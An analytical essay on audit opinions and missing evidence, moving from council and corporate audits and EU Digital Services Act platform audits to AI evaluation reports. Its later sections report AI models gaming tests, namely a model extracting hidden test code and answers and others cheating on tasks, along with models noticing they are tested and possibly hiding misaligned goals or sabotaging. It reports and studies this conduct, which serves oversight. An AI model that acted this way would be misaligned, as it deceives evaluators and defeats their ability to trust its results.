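| 2022–23 and earlier | 13 December 2024 |
| 2023–24 | 28 February 2025 |
| 2024–25 | 27 February 2026 |
| 2025–26 | 31 January 2027 |
| 2026–27 | 30 November 2027 |
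| 2027–28 | 30 November 2028 |

The regulations fixed the day on which the auditor had to report but did not lower the standard of evidence, so an auditor who had done little or no work on a council's accounts by that day generally had to disclaim an opinion. The Navy Working Capital Fund's two-year audit was the opposite solution, in which the auditors got more time and published no opinion in the meantime.

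A disclaimer issued because the backstop date arrived before the audit was finished provides little evidence about how the council is managed. The deadline is closer to a circumstance outside management's control than to management refusing the auditor access, although a council with chaotic records is more likely to have an unfinished audit when the date arrives. The heading and conclusion are the same whether the auditor lacked time or the council lacked evidence, so readers have to check the "Basis for Disclaimer of Opinion" section to learn which it was.

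Once an auditor has disclaimed, the missing assurance carries over into later years. Suppose a council reports reserves of £40 million in March 2024 and £43 million in March 2025, and nobody has audited the first figure. An auditor who verifies the second still cannot tell whether the council gained £3 million during the year:

change in reserves = closing reserves − opening reserves

The next year she can start from the £43 million and check that year's change. The comparative figures printed beside it will still be doubtful, and will remain so for another year. Even this timetable is optimistic, because councils divide their reserves into money they can spend and balances that exist only for accounting purposes, and the division depends on entries going back many years. Under National Audit Office guidance, auditors therefore rebuild assurance over several audits, starting with the balances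 they can verify now.

The gap in audited figures has affected the UK's government-wide accounts, as it has in the United States. The Comptroller and Auditor General disclaimed an opinion on the UK accounts for 2022–23, mainly because so many English councils had supplied unaudited figures or none. The next deadline for auditors is January 2027. Meeting it will not alone show that the system has recovered, because a disclaimer issued on time also counts as a completed audit.

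### Share prices around a modified opinion

Investors might sell when they read a qualified opinion, which would give the auditor's words force even without a regulator. Researchers look for this by measuring abnormal returns around the day of publication:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from movements in the market

The calculation cannot separate the effect of the opinion from that of other news that day. If a company publishes a heavy loss and a qualified opinion together and its shares fall 12% more than expected, the loss alone might explain 10 points of the fall, or all of it. The fall in Wirecard's shares after KPMG's report is hard to interpret because the company postponed its annual accounts the same day. Shares may also fall before an opinion is published if investors guess that it is coming.

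*Qualified audit opinions and stock prices* (Dodd, Dopuch, Holthausen and Leftwich, 1984) found little evidence that share prices fell when American companies disclosed qualified opinions. A 1986 study by three of the same researchers found significant falls when the news media reported a "subject to" qualified opinion. Media coverage may have given investors a clearer date on which to react. Journalists may also have picked the companies in the worst trouble, so the second study does not establish that an ordinary qualified opinion affects the share price.

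Those opinions mostly concerned uncertain future events such as lawsuits, which no longer lead to a qualification. Because the SEC does not accept scope-qualified opinions, American share prices offer little direct evidence of how investors respond when audit evidence is missing. China's stock exchanges have been more useful to researchers because companies there could publish modified opinions and keep trading. *An Emerging Market's Reaction to Initial Modified Audit Opinions* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2000) found that Shanghai share prices reacted negatively to these opinions, even after allowing for other announcements made at the same time. The market was new and the opinions were among the first of their kind, so investors elsewhere might respond differently.

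### Warnings inside favourable opinions

An auditor's words could be informative even if investors ignored them. In *Does Auditor Explanatory Language in Unqualified Audit Reports Indicate Increased Financial Misstatement Risk?*, Czerney, Schmidt and Thompson (2014) compared American companies whose favourable audit reports contained an extra explanatory paragraph with companies whose reports had none. The companies with the extra paragraph were more likely to restate their accounts later, that is, to correct errors they had already published.

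In principle, these companies had all received the same grade, so readers who looked only at the grade missed a sign of risk. But auditors add such paragraphs for many reasons, such as a change of accounting method or an earlier restatement. A company that has just changed its methods may make more mistakes whatever its auditor writes. The study therefore supports using the language as a warning, though it does not show that the auditor had detected the later error.

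### Shopping for a better opinion

A company that expects a bad opinion may look for a more accommodating auditor. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that American companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, but did not find that switching got them better opinions.

Lennox (2000) argued in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* that researchers should have been comparing the opinion a company received with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. In an invented example, 30% of a group of companies receive qualified opinions, the whole group changes auditors, and the rate is still 30% the following year. Switching appears to have made no difference, but if the companies' finances worsened in the meantime and the old auditors would have qualified 45%, switching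 spared 15 companies in every 100 a qualified opinion. A company can also shop for an opinion by keeping a lenient auditor it would otherwise have replaced.

Nobody can observe the opinion that a company would have received from the auditor it did not choose, so Lennox estimated it. He used data on British companies to model how auditors' reports depended on a company's condition, its previous opinion and whether it had changed auditors. He then predicted the report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors, and concluded that unfavourable reports would have been more common. On this evidence, British companies shopped for opinions successfully.

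Lennox's result depends on the accuracy of the model. If a company repairs its records while changing auditors, and the data do not capture the repairs, the method will wrongly attribute the improved opinion to the new auditor's leniency. A new auditor may also qualify the accounts, as MSKA did at Adani Ports after Deloitte left. Lennox's finding is still a reason to be cautious about severe penalties for a modified opinion, because they give companies a stronger incentive to find an auditor who will not issue one.

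## Audit opinions on online platforms and AI developers required by law

Companies also hire auditors to check things other than their accounts, such as their greenhouse gas emissions or their compliance with a law. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. Among other things, the auditors judge whether a platform has properly assessed the risks that its recommendation algorithms pose to public health and public debate. They must give one of three grades, and none of these is meant for cases where evidence is missing.

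### Assurance beyond financial statements

Most of these auditors are accountants. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, attributes 17 of the first 19 audits to EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The international standard for such work is the IAASB's ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*.

ISAE 3000 keeps most of ISA 705's approach to missing evidence, including the causes of a scope limitation, the rule on alternative procedures and the tests for "pervasive". The auditor checks a subject against stated *criteria*, such as the articles of a law. If a scope limitation is material, she must qualify her conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. The model disclaimer includes the words "we have not been able to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence to form a conclusion".

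Some rules are looser than those for financial audits. ISAE 3000 does not require a standard report layout and gives headings such as "Disclaimer of Conclusion" only as examples. It also lets auditors give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, which suits a law with dozens of duties.

ISAE 3000 also covers unsuitable criteria, a problem that financial auditors rarely face because accounting rules are detailed and well established. A new law may be so vague that two competent auditors would apply it differently. An auditor who discovers after accepting the work that her criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. If she stays, she has to give a qualified or adverse conclusion or a disclaimer, even if the company has given her every document she asked for.

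Auditors can also offer *limited assurance*, which requires less work than the reasonable assurance of a financial audit. They then phrase their conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company's statement is materially wrong. AI evaluators use similar language when they report that they found no sign of sabotage. Under ISAE 3000, however, auditors need enough evidence before they can use that phrase. Suppose an auditor plans to read 200 user complaints, but the company has lost them. The IAASB states that an auditor in this position may be unable to form a conclusion, even though she has seen no sign of a misstatement. If she does have enough evidence, she must still summarise her work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

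An auditor must normally refuse an engagement if the client's proposed terms would limit her work so much that she expects to disclaim a conclusion. This prevents a client from paying to have an auditor's name on an examination that could not have reached a conclusion.

### The three grades under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lists the three permitted audit opinions, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines them. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation with reasonable assurance, then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion.

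| Grade | Conclusion on one obligation | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Every conclusion is positive |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor comments on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not affect the conclusion | At least one conclusion is positive with comments, and none is negative |
| Negative | The platform did not comply | At least one conclusion is negative |

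Under the DSA, a "positive with comments" opinion is closer to a favourable opinion with advice attached than to a qualified opinion. Auditors give a qualified opinion to warn that something material is wrong or might be, but the comments in a DSA opinion might not cast doubt on compliance at all.

The Act requires an auditor who could not audit certain elements, or could not express an opinion, to explain the circumstances and the reasons. Prighter's *Recital 93*, which gives the legislators' explanation of the audit rules, mentions both elements that the auditor could not audit and elements on which she reached no conclusion. Article 8(8) of the delegated regulation repeats this duty, but Article 8 does not prescribe wording for a withheld conclusion or specify how one affects the overall grade.

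### One failure makes the whole opinion negative

The rule for combining conclusions has no test of pervasiveness, so a platform that breaches one minor obligation gets the same overall grade as one that breaches every obligation.

According to Compact (2026), a technology journal published by KPMG in the Netherlands, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion in the second round of audits. Only Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Yet just 6% of conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% in the first round. KPMG audits some of these platforms.

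A simple calculation explains how so few failures can produce so many negative opinions. Suppose an auditor examines 50 obligations, and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of at least one negative conclusion is:

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

In practice, failures are correlated, because a badly run platform tends to fail several duties at once. But a platform with many obligations will still find it hard to get a better grade. Readers learn little from a grade that nearly every platform receives, so they have to look at the conclusions on individual obligations.

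In each round of Compact's figures, the positive, positive-with-comments and negative shares add up to 100%, which leaves no share for conclusions that auditors withheld. It is worth checking whether the calculation omits those conclusions or counts them under one of the three grades.

Some companies have tried to restore the distinction that the law leaves out. In the 2024 audit report on YouTube, Google's legend for its management's own findings includes the label "Partial compliance (negative – except for)" (Google, 2024). The label uses "except for", the language of a qualified opinion, within "negative", the worst of the three grades.

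KPMG counted 25 platforms and search engines that had to be audited every year in 2025, up from 19 originally. The third round of audits, covering 2025–2026, adds the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Auditors give a separate opinion on each code a platform has signed, so failing to meet a code does not change the opinion on the platform's legal obligations.

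### Withholding a conclusion because a regulator is investigating

In the first round of DSA audits, auditors withheld conclusions mainly where the Commission was already investigating the platform. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook and KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok. Both sets included the duty to protect minors and Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights or public health.

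EY reasoned that the investigation might produce significant evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen, so it lacked sufficient appropriate evidence and expressed no conclusion. It reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and "did not impose any limitations on our procedures", so restricted access was not the reason. DSA auditors have a legal right to data, computer systems, testing environments and staff, which is far more access than most AI evaluators get.

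The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on an obligation under investigation. Albert reports that AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35 as a result. He suspects that auditors also feared legal claims if the Commission later contradicted them.

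Holznagel argues that the practice has no legal basis. Article 37 does not expressly exempt provisions under investigation. Platforms can remove sensitive information from the published report, so confidentiality does not justify skipping the audit, and the auditors had not claimed that it did. He also rejects a defence that nobody had raised, based on the right against self-incrimination, because that right is very limited for companies. The Act accepts that auditors will sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion, but the dispute is over whether somebody else's unfinished investigation prevents them from reaching one.

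The audit-risk formula helps here. Suppose an auditor accepts a 5% audit risk and initially sees a 10% chance that a platform has breached an obligation. Her procedures may miss up to half of such breaches. The Commission then opens a formal case, and she raises the chance to 50%. Her procedures may now miss only one breach in ten:

5% ÷ 50% = 10%

An investigation is therefore a reason to test more. The delegated regulation supports this, because it requires tests whenever the auditor has reasonable doubts about an obligation, and "external indications" of risk can create such doubts. Holznagel would count the opening of an investigation as such an indication.

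The auditors' position is strongest when extra testing cannot resolve the question. The Commission may hold internal documents or complaints that the auditor cannot find, or it may be about to adopt an unpublished interpretation of the law. But an auditor would need to show for each obligation that more testing would not help. Financial auditors face the same choice when a tax inspection is still open, and under the Chinese guidance on modified opinions they should reach a conclusion if they have enough evidence of their own.

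An auditor can test obligations while the Commission is investigating them, as FTI Consulting did when it audited X in the first round. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, covering systemic risks among other matters, but FTI still gave negative conclusions on parts of Articles 34 and 35. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X also treated its policy of leaving borderline posts online but limiting their reach only as a way to reduce risk, although the policy could also create risk.

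FTI withheld one conclusion because it could not verify that X had kept, or in some cases created, the documents that platforms must keep to support their risk assessments. X also said it had made a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it, and FTI included this in its criticisms of X's compliance. Missing documents can count differently under a law like this than in a financial audit. A company that loses an invoice may still have made the sale, but if the law requires a platform to make and document an assessment, failure to produce the document is itself some evidence of a breach.

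### BDO's 2025 report on X

X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and applies ISAE 3000. BDO divided X's 75 applicable obligations into three groups:

| Result | Obligations |
|---|---|
| Positive or positive with comments | 51 |
| Nothing had occurred that would put the obligation into practice, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes | 14 |
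| No conclusion, because of Commission proceedings | 10 |

The ten included the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The others concerned deceptive design, the handling of reports of illegal content, X's public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

BDO said that the opening of proceedings indicated that X might not be complying. It said it could not identify all the risks or design adequate tests because it had not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons or the benchmarks behind them. BDO called this a circumstance beyond X's control, which is one of the three causes of a scope limitation in ISAE 3000.

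This explanation combines two problems: the Commission may have evidence that BDO has not seen, and BDO may not know what criteria the Commission will apply. More documents from X might help fill the gap in evidence but would not clarify the criteria. A reader deciding how much to trust X would want to know which problem affected which obligation, because the duty to maintain an advertisement archive is much more specific than the duty to reduce risks to public debate.

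BDO wrote that its overall grade would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps, but that because of them the opinion was "'Negative' (Qualified)". The same facts could have led to several other grades.

| Rule | Overall result for X |
|---|---|
| DSA rule for combining conclusions, read literally | Positive with comments, because no single conclusion was negative |
| DSA rule for an auditor who cannot give an opinion | No overall opinion, with reasons |
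| ISAE 3000, if the gap is material but not pervasive | Qualified conclusion |
| ISAE 3000, if the gap is material and pervasive | Disclaimer of conclusion |
| BDO's report | "Negative" (Qualified) |

The literal reading would have been the most misleading, because an auditor could withhold a conclusion on every difficult obligation and still give a favourable grade. BDO avoided this by grading X "negative", but under the delegated regulation that grade means a platform has breached at least one obligation, and BDO had not found that X had breached any.

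Under the heading "Negative Opinion", BDO used almost exactly the model wording for a disclaimer and applied it to X's compliance as a whole, although it had stated earlier in the report that its evidence was sufficient and appropriate for its opinion. A reader could conclude that X had failed, that X had mostly passed, or that BDO didn't know. BDO also wrote that it had expressed conclusions on all 75 obligations, but it expressed none on ten of them.

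The choice between a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer would have depended on whether the auditor judged the gap pervasive. The ten obligations are only 13% of the total, but that count gives the duty to publish a contact address the same weight as the duty to assess systemic risks. An auditor who considered the risk duties fundamental to the Act could reasonably call the gap pervasive. If she also followed ISA 705's rule against piecemeal opinions, she would then have to say little about the 51 favourable conclusions. The DSA instead requires a conclusion on each obligation, so readers at least learn where the gaps are.

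However, a reader skimming for gaps in the audit could easily miss the ten provisions. BDO listed them in a table headed "Summary of Not Applicable Sub Articles", with a colour marking them as under investigation. The ten do apply to X, but the same table includes provisions addressed to regulators and others that do not concern X at all. X's management also described its obligations as within the audit's scope "except for those indicated in Appendix 1", the appendix that contains this table. That wording does not distinguish provisions the parties left out of the audit from those the auditor tried and failed to examine.

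### How X replied

A platform must answer its auditor's recommendations in an *audit implementation report*. After the first round, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. Albert lists X's reasons: the Commission's investigation was still open, the meaning of the obligations was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

When an auditor withholds a conclusion, the platform has less to respond to. The delegated regulation requires recommendations only when a conclusion is negative or positive with comments, so an auditor who reaches no conclusion on an obligation need not make any. By contrast, FTI's criticisms forced X to state publicly why it would not act.

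The reply form has fields for what the platform has done, when and with what result, or for why it has not followed a recommendation. In at least one entry of its report, X (2025) answered "Not applicable" in all of these fields.

Albert suspects that X changed auditors because it could expect BDO, as a member of the European Contact Group, to withhold conclusions. Of the original 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between rounds. The timing fits opinion shopping, but one case cannot establish it. Lennox's method would compare BDO's report with the one FTI would have written in 2025, which does not exist. X might also have fixed some of the problems by then. BDO's overall grade was also negative, but X avoided a second set of adverse findings on systemic risk.

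On 5 December 2025, about a week after the platforms published their second-round reports, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations it had been investigating since 2023. BDO had withheld conclusions on the provisions under formal proceedings, so the fine presumably concerned some of the ten. The Commission's systemic-risk investigation was still open. If auditors wait for such cases to end, including any appeals, the most disputed obligations could go unaudited for years.

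### Company benchmarks and unexamined algorithms

A positive conclusion can also provide less assurance than it appears to. Under the delegated regulation, auditors must base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. EY's contract for the Facebook audit excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY left Meta, Facebook's owner, to define ambiguous terms.

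Holznagel gives the example of the DSA's requirement that platforms suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defines this as seven or more violations in a year, after which it blocks access to the user's content in the affected country for 24 hours. An auditor who tests Facebook against that definition can establish that Facebook follows its own rule, but not that the rule satisfies the law. If she thinks Facebook meets the benchmark but the benchmark is too weak, the regulation lets her say so in a comment and still give a favourable conclusion.

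Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree. FTI did this in places. For example, it used standard readability tests to judge whether X's terms were written in plain language, and reported its benchmark. ISAE 3000 lends his view some support, because an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable cannot give an ordinary favourable conclusion.

Auditors also excluded the algorithms from their assurance. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that it did not express an opinion or "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY inspected documents and code for YouTube's recommendation system and checked that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. On Holznagel's reading, EY did not judge whether the system's design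 created the risks covered by Article 34.

EY put this exclusion under "Inherent limitations". In a financial audit, that term covers limits common to all audits, such as the possibility of a skilled forgery, whereas a decision not to assess an algorithm limits only the audit in which it is made. If the algorithm is central to an obligation, the auditor needs evidence about it, and under ISAE 3000 a material gap in that evidence should change the conclusion on the obligation. A general statement near the front of the report leaves the favourable conclusion in place, and a reader who turns straight to the page on Article 34 may miss the exclusion.

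### Audit rules for AI developers

Governments have begun to apply the same idea to AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who should do the checking. SB 813 originally proposed private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then justify the omission in its report to the EU's AI Office, whereas under the DSA the auditor explains any gaps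 in the audit.

An auditor of an AI developer could face every difficulty that arose under the DSA. Suppose a law imposes 20 duties, and the developer withholds the records for one of them, which concerns the security of its most capable model. If the law copied the DSA's rule for combining conclusions, a literal reading of the rule would let the auditor find the other 19 duties fulfilled, add a minor comment on one of them, and give a favourable overall grade. If she followed BDO's example, she would give a negative grade without having found a breach.

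When a law prescribes the wording of an auditor's conclusion, ISAE 3000 requires her to consider whether readers might misunderstand it and whether an additional explanation would prevent this. If no explanation would be enough, she must decline the work unless the law obliges her to accept it, in which case she may not state in her report that she followed ISAE 3000.

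## How AI evaluation reports now describe tests that failed or were not run

When evidence is missing, AI developers and outside testers mostly choose their own words to describe the gap. Some state plainly that they reached no conclusion. Others publish several incompatible results, rely on a substitute check or mention the gap in a footnote. How much readers learn about the missing evidence depends on who wrote the report and how much of it they read.

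### Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4.6

In January 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave Apollo Research early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model it released the following month. Apollo looked for misalignment, a tendency to act on harmful goals or against the developer's intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a summary of this work that Apollo endorsed and helped write.

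Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no "egregious misalignment", but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it believed it could learn little more without substantial further experiments that would take significant time to develop. According to the summary, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

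A simple calculation shows why good behaviour counts for so little when a model recognises the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model that doesn't notice the test passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%:

(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

In a made-up example, if a dangerous model notices the test and passes 98% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 5% to 4.9%. A tester who cannot tell whether the model noticed the test learns almost nothing from a pass.

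In its summary, Apollo does most of what an auditor does in a disclaimer. It withholds a conclusion, gives the reason and tells readers how much weight to put on the work. American auditors are not allowed to describe their procedures in a disclaimer, but Apollo also mentions its favourable preliminary result. The summary's final sentence helps prevent misreading, though someone could still quote the result without it.

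The cause is harder to classify because the model's awareness of the test was outside anyone's immediate control, but Apollo also lacked time. Anthropic first corrected the published system card on 6 February, so at most 13 days passed between Apollo's first access and publication. Neither company says in the passage whether Apollo could have had longer. If Apollo stopped because of the release date, Anthropic was partly responsible for the gap.

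Readers can also miss the passage, which has its own heading but is on page 119 of a document of more than 200 pages. At the start of the chapter on alignment, Anthropic names two outside assessors: the UK AI Security Institute, and Andon Labs, which tested how the model ran a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic doesn't mention Apollo there or in the key findings on the next three pages.

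Leaving Apollo off a list of evidence is defensible, because Apollo had disclaimed any evidence. Leaving it out of the key findings matters more, because Anthropic says there that it does not think evaluation awareness is keeping it from learning about important alignment problems. A reader who stops at the key findings will not know that evaluation awareness led an outside tester to withhold its assessment. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic could also draw on real use of the model and on tools for examining its internal workings. But readers need to know both positions to judge how much Anthropic's confidence depends on that additional evidence.

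The UK AI Security Institute handled a similar doubt differently. It tested an early version of the model for three working days and reported finding no case of it sabotaging AI safety research, but warned that the model might behave differently outside the test. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, yet when shown two conversations and asked which was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time. An auditor would have had to decide whether that doubt was serious enough to change the opinion, but readers of the system card have to judge that themselves.

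### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures AI progress partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a set of software tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

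| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The middle interval's upper bound of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest estimate with the result for Claude Opus 4.6 and describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. A reader could therefore conclude either that the model was no better than one released months earlier or that it was far ahead of every other model.

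An invented example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. A model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard the four. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, shorter if it counts as success, and equal to it if the four are discarded.

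Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives a model the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

Testers can sometimes avoid the choice by repeating the test. After publishing the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in a version of BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for specific facts. It blocked the leaked answers and ran the 11 problems again, which auditors would call an alternative procedure. The model solved eight of them properly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so the repeat made the correction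 more accurate.

METR does not report a repeat run that settled the question for GPT-5.6 Sol. It notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a new run might have introduced a different uncertainty. METR put all three estimates in the summary of its post and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. Many readers would have remembered only the number if METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate with a note about its standard method.

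METR still drew a conclusion from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It believed that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

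How good this substitute evidence needs to be depends on the claim it supports. METR needed to show only that the model fell short of a very high threshold, which takes less precision than estimating its time horizon. But a trend describes what new models are usually like, and testing is done partly to catch unusual models. The other scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, so an auditor would want to know how far METR had checked them.

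METR opens the post with a note on its independence. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text because it drew on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### METR's ratings of Anthropic's sabotage report

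METR has also reviewed a developer's safety claims, which is closer to what a financial auditor does. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that Claude Opus 4.6 poses a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models, and supports its case with four general claims.

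In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the organisation rates 15 conclusions and supporting claims on three scales.

| What METR rates | Ratings given |
|---|---|
| Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim? | Sufficient for 7, significant issues for 8 |
| Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain the evidence clearly? | Sufficient for 14, not applicable for 1 |
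| Agreement: does METR think the evidence strongly supports the claim? | Agree with 9, mostly agree with 5, uncertain about 1 |

On the first two scales, METR rates a problem a *significant issue* if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's key conclusion, and a *critical issue* if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. The reviewer has to consider how much of the report a problem affects, as an auditor does when testing for pervasiveness.

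The categories of significant and critical issue work less well when the reviewer cannot tell whether the conclusion is right. Suppose a developer withheld all its evidence about safeguards, and the reviewer could not judge the overall risk. The gap would affect the key conclusion, so it would be more than a significant issue. But a critical issue requires the reviewer to disagree with the conclusion, and the reviewer would have no grounds for doing so. METR could rate its agreement "Uncertain", but it does not define that rating or say how much evidence must be missing before it applies.

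METR was uncertain about the third general claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought that models could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and that Anthropic had not investigated closely enough how this changed their behaviour. METR had also seen the model cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, and thought other misbehaviour, some of it perhaps more serious, could have gone undetected.

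This doubt makes the second claim less reassuring. Anthropic states there that its assessment, including external testing, "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". METR agreed, since the claim accurately describes what the assessment found. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the assessment would probably have found such goals, and METR doubted that it would. The claim also does not specify which external tests it includes, so readers need to know that Apollo's testing cannot count towards it.

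METR found that the doubt affected three of the eight routes to sabotage, because Anthropic's arguments about those three relied on the alignment assessment. It "mostly" agreed that each of the three contributed little risk, and it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. However, it stated in its executive summary that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. An auditor in a similar position might have written that the conclusion was sound "except for the possible effects of" the untested ability to hide goals. METR's main rating is simply "Agree", so readers have to connect it with the "Uncertain" further down.

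METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence helps, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. It is also weak evidence against the most worrying possibility, that a misaligned model is behaving well to avoid getting caught. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle do this for many months, although it considers this very unlikely.

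### A scan that missed 4% of the training environments

One of Anthropic's arguments concerned *reinforcement learning environments*, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for good results. A model rewarded for seeking power in some of these tasks could learn to seek it elsewhere. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, detailed information about each environment and asked it to rate this risk from 0 to 100. None scored above 18.

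In a footnote, Anthropic excludes "a small minority of environments where the grader failed to run", without giving a figure. METR learned privately that the scan had failed for 4% of environments and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of whether those looked more worrying than the others. METR said that this check had substantially reduced its uncertainty. The check and further information about the scans led METR to reclassify a significant issue as a minor one.

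How much a 4% gap matters depends on why the scan failed. Suppose there are 1,000 environments and the scan works on 960, finding none that is dangerous. If the 40 failures are random, a standard 95% upper limit on the share of dangerous environments is about 3 ÷ 960, or 0.3%. The expected number among the missing 40 would then be at most:

40 × 0.003 ≈ 0.1

If the scan fails mostly on the largest and strangest environments, however, the results from the other 960 are weak evidence about the missing 40. Anthropic's check therefore addressed the right problem. A financial auditor could accept a similar substitute and give an unmodified opinion, but she would first need her own evidence that the check was reliable. METR relied on Anthropic's account of a check that Anthropic had carried out itself.

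Later experience gives some reason for caution about such checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the company's automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During a month-long freeze in April, the company flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Those reviews looked for different faults from the February scan, so they do not show that the scan was wrong.

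### Redacted passages and private answers

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report but showed them to METR. METR assessed what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the hidden text was material to any of METR's disagreements.

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It found that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.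 The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

This gives readers an outsider's judgement, which they could not form themselves, on whether the hidden text would have changed their understanding. But it covers only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and the 4% figure was one of those answers. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them in its report.

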